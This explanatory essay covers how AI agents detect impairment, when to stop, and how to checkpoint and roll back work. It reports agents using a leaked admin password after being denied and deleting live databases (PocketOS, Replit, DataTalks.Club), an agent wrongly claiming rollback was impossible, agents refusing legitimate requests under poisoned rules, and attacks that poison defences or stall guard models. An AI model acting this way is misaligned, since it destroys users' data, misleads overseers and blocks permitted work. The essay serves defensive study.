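While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw the model repeatedly recognise an error without being able to correct it, which the model's 2026 system card calls "answer thrashing". In one example, Claude worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 cm² but kept writing 48, even after noticing the error ("I keep writing 48 by accident") and correcting it. It eventually blamed a demon and said that its fingers were possessed. Its final solution derived 24 but gave the answer as 48.

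The cause was a fault in the training data, which listed the wrong answer to the problem, so training had rewarded Claude for answering 48. When Anthropic traced the answer back through the model's activations, it found a pattern that promoted "48" and was already active while Claude read the problem. The memorised answer was a dormant fault that took effect when this problem appeared, just as the Claude Code bug took effect when a user returned to an old session.

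Claude detected the error and could state the correct answer, but it still could not control the next word it wrote. This suggests that a model can notice a fault and still respond unsafely. A user who saw only the last line would have received a wrong answer with no warning, even though Claude had identified the problem many times. Simple software could have caught the error by comparing the boxed answer with the line above it. The case is not strong evidence that Claude has insight into its activations, because it probably found the error by reading what it had written, as Llama did.

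Anthropic found the same behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview, though about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, and estimates that it occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts. It also affected variable names in code, which suggests that models can get stuck on memorised sequences of many kinds, even when nobody has mislabelled an answer. Claude Mythos Preview usually recovered, but it sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list. An empty answer avoids stating something false only if the recipient knows that the model failed. For example, a program that had requested a list of security flaws could treat an empty list as meaning that there were none.

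An outside monitor might look for signs of thrashing in the activations. Anthropic found that, averaged over 40 examples, patterns associated with stubbornness and outrage rose at the first wrong answer and returned to normal when the model recovered. But these signs may not be specific enough to thrashing. A pattern linked to panic in Opus 4.6 was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, including many with no visible distress. Thrashing was far rarer, so most alarms based on this pattern would be false.

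Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed behaviour when people used Opus 4.6 in ordinary pilot tests, and it expects thrashing to be very rare outside training.

### Is this introspection?

Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate, depends on that state, and isn't something the model could infer from its own output. The model must also represent the state internally before reporting it, but Lindsey's experiments did not show this directly. Lindsey describes this introspective ability as "highly unreliable" and says the mechanisms behind it may be shallow.

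An injection may bias a model toward saying yes without the model detecting it. According to Rubin and colleagues, Hahami and colleagues found in 2025 that injections could have this effect, and therefore preferred to ask which sentence had changed. Lindsey had tested for a general bias by asking unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no, and injections did not produce more yes answers.

Lederman and Mahowald used more demanding checks. They asked Qwen whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, injecting a thought into Qwen made it say yes to this question about as often as to the question about itself. Even at a layer where its reports about itself seemed more trustworthy, Qwen said in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It still reported real injections more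 often than it made either of these claims, so they concluded that bias explains only part of the effect.

Macar and colleagues found further evidence against a simple bias. If an injection worked only by pushing the activations towards "yes", the opposite injection should push them towards "no". For pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, they injected the difference between the two concepts, once in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, Gemma reported an injection both times.

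Lederman and Mahowald accept that the models can introspect but argue that the models sense only that something is unusual and then guess what it is. When Qwen claimed to detect an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the real concept was. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words on average. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. Macar and colleagues also found that detecting and identifying a concept depend on largely separate mechanisms.

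In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether even the detection is introspective. In the original experiment, every trial with an injection was also unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing anything unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but injected nothing into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported these prompts as injections. When they could choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

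Singh and colleagues also make a more philosophical objection. A system could use a simple rule to output "my activations were altered" whenever its activations became unusually large. Its reports might be very accurate, but few people would say that it monitored its own mind. Researchers therefore need to show how a model arrives at its report, as well as that the report is accurate. Singh and colleagues argue that these experiments have not established introspection in models, but they do not claim that models lack it.

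The noise experiments address part of this criticism, because a model that identifies which of two ordinary sentences was disturbed can't be reacting to a strange prompt. But it could still be using a simple cue such as the size of the activations, and Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that such cues are easy to find. There is good evidence that models can detect a disturbance, at least in the models and conditions tested, but much weaker evidence that they understand what they have detected.

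An alarm would help an agent stop safely even if the alarm did not count as introspection. But the confusion that Singh and colleagues found is a practical problem, because the right response depends on the cause. If a hostile prompt has disturbed the agent, someone should remove the text, but after a computer fault the agent should run on another machine instead. Some unusual prompts need no intervention, such as a request for a story narrated by someone obsessed with apples, which does not impair the model.

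### From the laboratory to real faults

A failing chip, a damaged copy of a model's weights or a bug in the software that runs it could disturb the model's activations. As in the experiments, the text might be unchanged, and the model would have to judge the fault with the same processing the fault had disturbed. The experiments therefore reproduce the common-cause problem well.

These experiments are less realistic about how faults arise. Researchers chose the layers and strengths that gave clear results, and they usually warned the model and asked about the disturbance immediately. In the noise experiments, they also disturbed the model's activity on only one sentence of the prompt. Damaged weights would affect every token, so the model would have no normal activity for comparison.

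Weak faults could be a particular problem because they might spoil an agent's results without the agent noticing. Seed-OSS-36B, one of the models in the study by Fornasiere and colleagues, could not locate dropout at all until the researchers set more than about a third of the affected values to zero. It still answered the easy comprehension questions, but those cannot show whether harder work, such as a long calculation, would have suffered.

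The steering experiment is closer to a mid-task fault, since the disturbance continued throughout the reply and the prompt was ordinary and contained no warning. But the models only had to write an explanation. They had no tools or saved notes and no actions to undo, and they could recover by starting the answer again.

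## When should an agent stop, and in what state should it leave its work?

When an alarm goes off during a task, the agent or its harness has to decide whether to stop. Stopping at the wrong moment can do as much damage as carrying on.

### The stopping rule

Let *p* be the probability that the agent is impaired, given all the evidence so far. Let *H* be the harm that stopping would prevent if the agent is impaired, and *C* the cost of stopping if it isn't. Stopping saves *H* with probability *p* and wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it pays when

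*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Put another way, *H* has to be more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times *C*.

Suppose one step in 1,000 is impaired, and a detector catches 90% of impaired steps but also flags 5% of healthy ones. Out of 100,000 steps, 100 are impaired and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy steps. A flagged step therefore has only a 1.8% chance of being impaired (90 out of 5,085), so stopping at every flag is worthwhile only if stopping an impaired step prevents more than about 55 times the harm a needless stop causes.

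*H* depends mostly on what the agent is about to do. Stopping before it reads a file prevents almost no harm, but if it is about to delete a table of customers, *H* could be thousands of times *C*, and a 1.8% chance is more than enough reason to stop. It therefore makes sense to set a separate threshold for each kind of action. The rule is also based only on average outcomes, so an operator who couldn't survive the worst case may want the agent to stop at a lower *p*.

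### False alarms over 200 steps

In a healthy run of 200 steps, the same detector raises ten false alarms on average. If the steps are independent, only about one healthy run in 28,500 has no false alarms, so an agent that stopped at the first alarm would almost never finish a run of this length.

For 95% of healthy runs to finish, the detector could flag only about one healthy step in 3,900. A threshold that strict will miss more impairments. If it caught 40% of them, the detector would raise 40 true alarms and about 26 false ones in 100,000 steps, so an alarm would mean a 61% chance of impairment. Stopping at an alarm would be the better choice even if *H* were somewhat smaller than *C*, but 60% of the impaired steps would go unflagged.

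The alternative is to keep the sensitive detector and check its alarms. If a second check has the same error rates and fails for different reasons, it confirms 81 of the 90 true alarms and only about 250 of the 4,995 false ones. The chance of impairment after a confirmed alarm rises to 24%, and *H* now has to be only about three times *C*.

Two systems that abort failing agents early set their thresholds for the whole run. *StopLoss* (2026) uses a small language model to score a run every three steps, starting after step 5. Like the whole-journey thresholds for cars, its threshold is based on the highest score in each successful run. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies simple classifiers to the agent's activations in the early rounds and chooses the thresholds jointly, so that a set share of successful runs passes every check. With a target of 90%, this saved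 more computation than the best single check for every model and environment tested. Losing one successful run in ten may be acceptable when the agent can try again, but it would not be for an agent that sends payments.

### Can the agent estimate *p* itself?

The rule is only as good as the estimate of *p*, and the obvious way to get one is to ask the agent how the task is going. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. A quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run, the same model that was doing the work estimated the chance of success.

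| Model | Runs that succeeded | Mean estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | AUROC at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.52 |

Claude's last estimate looks fairly sensible on average, but an AUROC of 0.52 means it hardly distinguished the runs that would succeed from those that would fail. Its confidence actually fell slightly more in the successful runs, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". An operator who stopped Claude whenever it became doubtful would have stopped both successful and failing runs.

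Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call on another set of programming tasks. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, the opposite of what happened to Opus 4.5. The tasks, models and prompts all differed, so it's hard to say why. In another experiment, models could accept or decline coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. A model may therefore apply the stopping rule correctly and still go wrong because its estimate of *p* is too high.

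Models also tend to recognize late that a task is likely to fail. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs to five frontier models and asked at each turn whether the task was still achievable within its budget. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task achievable over 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Even so, stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, the most cautious about giving up, wrongly judged the task impossible in 2.2% of the turns in successful runs, but would have stopped only 62 of its 169 failed runs.

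Training helps agents predict their own failures, at least with small models. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a seven-billion-parameter agent for stating a confidence that matched the task's final outcome. In three simulated environments, the agent's AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Some of that gain comes from knowing how far along the run is. In two of the environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained agent. The agent also learned mainly which tasks it would fail, and was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The second ability is what matters for noticing impairment, because a fault usually affects some attempts at a task and not others.

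Operators can correct overconfident estimates by checking how often runs with a given estimate succeeded. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this because it found that agents' stated confidence could rank cases but not serve as a probability. However, the correction can't add information about which runs succeeded. When Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT's reviews of finished work, the estimates matched the results almost perfectly on average. But the original reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58, so most corrected estimates must have been close to the overall success rate of 35%.

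These studies all measured failure in general, which doesn't necessarily indicate impairment, since a healthy agent can fail a hard task. A better way to estimate *p* for impairment is probably to combine a record of how often real faults occur with a separate detector whose miss and false-alarm rates were measured by injecting faults. The agent's own doubt can then be one more reason to check.

### Rewarding only the stop

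An agent with good evidence also has to act on it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave GPT-5.5 64 tasks in a computer terminal that could not be completed, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. It identified the obstacle in 54 of them but stopped properly in only 26. (Stopping properly meant making the formal stop itself, giving the right reason and not inventing a result.)

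The researchers then had software search for better harnesses, leaving the model unchanged. When the search rewarded only correct stops, the rate of correct stops on the terminal tasks used in the search rose from 45% to 94%. On new customer-service tasks, however, a harness selected the same way stopped correctly no more often than before (8 of 32), and the number of feasible tasks it solved fell from 19 of 32 to 9. A harness selected for both solving tasks and stopping correctly still solved 19 and stopped correctly in 10. Each figure comes from a single run per task, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 19 to 9 is a good reason for any test of stopping to count needless stops too.

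### What a halt can break

Suppose an agent moves €500 between two accounts by debiting one and then crediting the other. If the harness kills it between the two calls, the money has left the first account but not reached the second. An agent killed while editing a locked file may leave the lock behind, so nobody else can edit the file. If other agents are waiting for the killed agent's result, they may wait indefinitely, or give up and start the same job again.

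*C* therefore depends on timing as much as *H* does. A stop between two transfers may take somebody a few minutes to sort out, while a stop in the middle of one may take a day of accounting. As in the earlier invoice example, the agent should leave no piece of work half-done. The harness can create more safe stopping points by grouping changes that belong together into a *transaction*, which a database applies completely or not at all. It can also replace permanent locks with ones that expire. But if the agent is only slow, its lock may expire while it is still working, and a second agent may start editing. The file store then needs a way to refuse writes from the holder of the old lock.

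*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, describes a good pause as one in which the agent stops making changes, holds or cancels queued operations, saves a checkpoint, reports that it has paused and waits for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the order to stop but carries on fails the test.

### Six responses, from mild to severe

Halting is the last of several options. A cheaper response has a smaller *C*, so weaker evidence justifies it. Suppose a recheck costs one cent and a needless halt costs $50 of an engineer's time. At a 1.8% chance of impairment, the recheck is worthwhile if it prevents more than 56 cents of harm, while the halt is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about $2,800.

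| Response | When it fits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck against a trusted source | After almost any alarm | The source has the same fault |
| Drop to read-only access | The recheck fails or is unclear | The agent finds another way to write |
| Ask a person | One missing fact or permission would settle the matter | The question describes the problem wrongly |
| Roll back to a checkpoint | Bad changes exist and someone knows when they began | Effects outside the checkpoint remain |
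| Hand over | The work must go on, but not with this agent | The notes are missing or false |
| Halt | Any further action could do harm | Work stops halfway |

This order is a guide that agents need not always follow. For example, an agent about to wipe a disk should halt first and recheck afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar scale, from throttling and pausing through isolation to termination. It recommends keeping these controls outside the agent's own reasoning, and it makes whoever runs the environment responsible for stopping the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.

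Read-only access works only if the software enforces it. A written instruction can get lost, as Summer Yue's did, and an agent that finds a password can bypass even an enforced restriction. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open-weight models limited accounts and left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had denied them something, but Qwen3.5-9B came across the password in 70 trials and used it in 20. The paper also describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, in which a coding agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token with far too many permissions in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held the live database and its backups.

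Permission limits must also block the specific actions that could cause harm. In the same experiments, the accounts that database makers recommend for applications could not drop whole tables, but most could still delete rows. On four of the databases, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, using these accounts barely changed how much original data was lost. Read-only access for an agent that may be impaired should therefore rule out deleting and updating rows as well as dropping tables.

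The experiments with an escalation tool showed that asking works best when the agent has an explicit way to do it. The agent then has to act on the answer. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that web agents often kept working from outdated assumptions after a user interrupted them with new instructions. After any pause, an agent should reread the current state of its work before it changes anything.

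An agent that leaves its handover notes until the end may never write them. In at least 20% of the trials where Kaya's agents did damage, they left no usable account of it, mostly because they had run out of turns. The harness can avoid this by keeping its own log of every change as it happens.

### Checkpoints and undo

A checkpoint is a saved state that the agent can return to. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a short note on what went wrong. The system then restores that checkpoint and adds the note.

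GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62.2% of 82 long engineering tasks without the system and 87.8% with it. The researchers also took 50 failed runs and continued each one from the same point, with and without the option to rewind. 30% of the runs recovered with the option, compared with 8% without it.

Leaving out parts of the system shows why it works.

| What the system restores | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Context and files, with a note on the failed attempt | 87.8% |
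| Files and note, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Context and files, but no note | 51.2% |
| Context and note, but not the files | 43.9% |
| Nothing (the agent just continues) | 62.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. A careless rollback can cause the kind of impairment it was meant to repair, because if it rewinds the context but not the files, the context describes a workspace that no longer exists.

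Rolling back also requires a checkpoint from before the fault. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the runs whose length could be compared, the error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. Some part of the system flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. A language model made these judgements and nobody checked them by hand, but they fit the AgentRewind results, where the note on the failed attempt made a large difference.

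AgentRewind restores only files. It can't undo an email or a payment, and rolling back can cause the agent to send one again. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a payee who makes an agent's software crash just after a transfer. The software returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent requests the transfer again. Because the agent's language model generates the request afresh, it may have a different reference number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the paper's survey guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once. The harness can prevent the repeat payment by storing the reference number where the rollback won't affect it.

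Products differ in how they save and resume work. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), LangGraph, a popular framework, reruns every step after the chosen checkpoint, including tool calls. By default, CrewAI saves a checkpoint only when a task is complete, so a crash mid-task could lose the record of what that task had already done. Research has paid little attention to these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included ways to undo outside effects.

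An agent may also be wrong about what it can undo. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and told him that a rollback was impossible. Kaya and colleagues report that the platform's rollback then restored the data.

### A database migration

Suppose an agent has to split a single address field into street, city and postcode for two million customers. Before the agent starts, an engineer makes a backup that the agent can't access and tests that it can be restored. The agent adds three new columns and keeps the old one. It then uses an address-parsing tool to fill the new columns in 200 batches of 10,000 customers. Each batch is one transaction, which also writes the batch number to a progress table.

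At batch 120 the parser begins returning blank postcodes. A simple check on the number of blanks misses the problem in that batch but raises an alarm in batch 121, which the agent has not yet committed.

1. The harness rechecks 20 of the blank addresses against the old column. The postcodes are there, so the alarm is real.
2. It cancels batch 121 and switches the agent to a read-only account. The database discards the unfinished batch.
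3. The agent looks back through the finished batches and finds that the blanks began in batch 120.
4. It asks an engineer for permission to clear the new columns for that batch.
5. With write access to those columns and the progress table only, it clears them and removes batch 120 from the table. Batches 1 to 119 stay as they are.
6. Another team owns the parser, so the agent hands over. Its note says which batches are complete, that the old column is intact and that the application still uses it.

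The migration is now unfinished but harmless, and it can stay that way for a week. If the alarm had been false, the agent would have lost only the time spent on step 1. At a 5% false alarm rate, ten 30-second rechecks would add five minutes to the whole migration, while ten halts with a half-hour human review each would add five hours.

Mistakes in the later steps are more serious. Customers will notice any mistake once the application uses the new columns. After someone deletes the old column, the only other copy of its data is in the backup. Deleting the column raises *H* sharply, so the deletion should wait for a person's approval, preferably some days later.

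The state an interrupted agent leaves behind also depends on the database. In PostgreSQL, a program can put changes to the structure of tables into a transaction, so that they "all apply atomically or not at all", according to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL*. If the harness cuts the connection halfway through, PostgreSQL undoes the changes. In MySQL and Oracle, a command such as creating a table immediately makes the earlier changes in the transaction permanent, according to PHP's documentation. MySQL may therefore keep part of the new structure after the same interruption.

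The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. In February 2026 a coding agent migrating infrastructure for DataTalks.Club destroyed the live database and its automatic snapshots, and only a copy held by Amazon's support staff saved the data. When Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes on four databases, the database makers' minimum backup procedures recovered all the protected data. *Pollard* (2026), a system for controlling agents, requires operators to let running work finish, settle open reservations and take a backup before any migration. It also won't modify a database whose version it doesn't recognise.

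### When caution is the target

An attacker who can't make an agent do harm may still be able to make it stop. In November 2026, *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* showed that this can take little effort. The attack targeted Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which analyzes harmful runs and writes security rules for future ones. The researchers hid an instruction in text that an agent would read in a simulated Slack workspace. The instruction was to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent obeyed. SED correctly classified the run as harmful, but it wrote an overly broad rule that treated adding people as dangerous in itself.

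Agents running on a Nemotron model completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people without this attack, but only 18 after it. In each of the ten poisoned runs, at least one legitimate request was refused, while unrelated tasks continued as before. SED also still blocked the original attack, so testing only its security would not have revealed the problem. Later harmless use raised the success rate to about 60–65%, but the researchers never saw SED delete the rule.

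The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Three newer models (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3) ignored it, which left SED with nothing to learn from. But the same damage can occur without an attacker, because SED sometimes classified legitimate work, such as adding a colleague, as harmful and could write a restrictive rule as a result. An ordinary false alarm causes one needless stop, but if a defence learns from it, the agent stops needlessly every time the rule applies.

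In a second batch of tests, poisoned Nemotron agents completed 52% of legitimate requests. Showing SED a similar but harmless case when it wrote the rule raised this to 82%, and automatically testing each new rule on invented legitimate requests raised it to 88%. With gpt-oss-120b, showing the harmless case worked better. Neither repair restored full service, partly because agents sometimes refused a legitimate request even when the rule allowed it.

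Attackers can also stall the monitor. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that makes a guard model reason for up to 148 times as long as normal. If the harness waits for the guard's verdict before each action, the agent in effect stops. Allowing the action after a time limit keeps the agent running, but lets an attacker bypass the guard by delaying it. If the harness allows only reads after the time limit, the agent can keep reading without making unchecked changes, though its work still stalls.

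Deliberate false alarms also weaken the stopping rule. If an attacker can make the detector in the first example flag half of all healthy steps instead of 5%, an alarm means only a 0.18% chance of impairment, and *H* has to be 555 times *C*. Operators who follow the rule will then ignore most alarms, including the real ones. One fault or attack can also hit many agents at once and overwhelm the people who answer their questions, as the San Francisco blackout did with Waymo's cars. Automatic rechecks limit this damage if they use evidence the attacker can't alter. In the migration, the recheck compared the parser's output with the old column, which a poisoned web page or a stalled guard model could not have changed.
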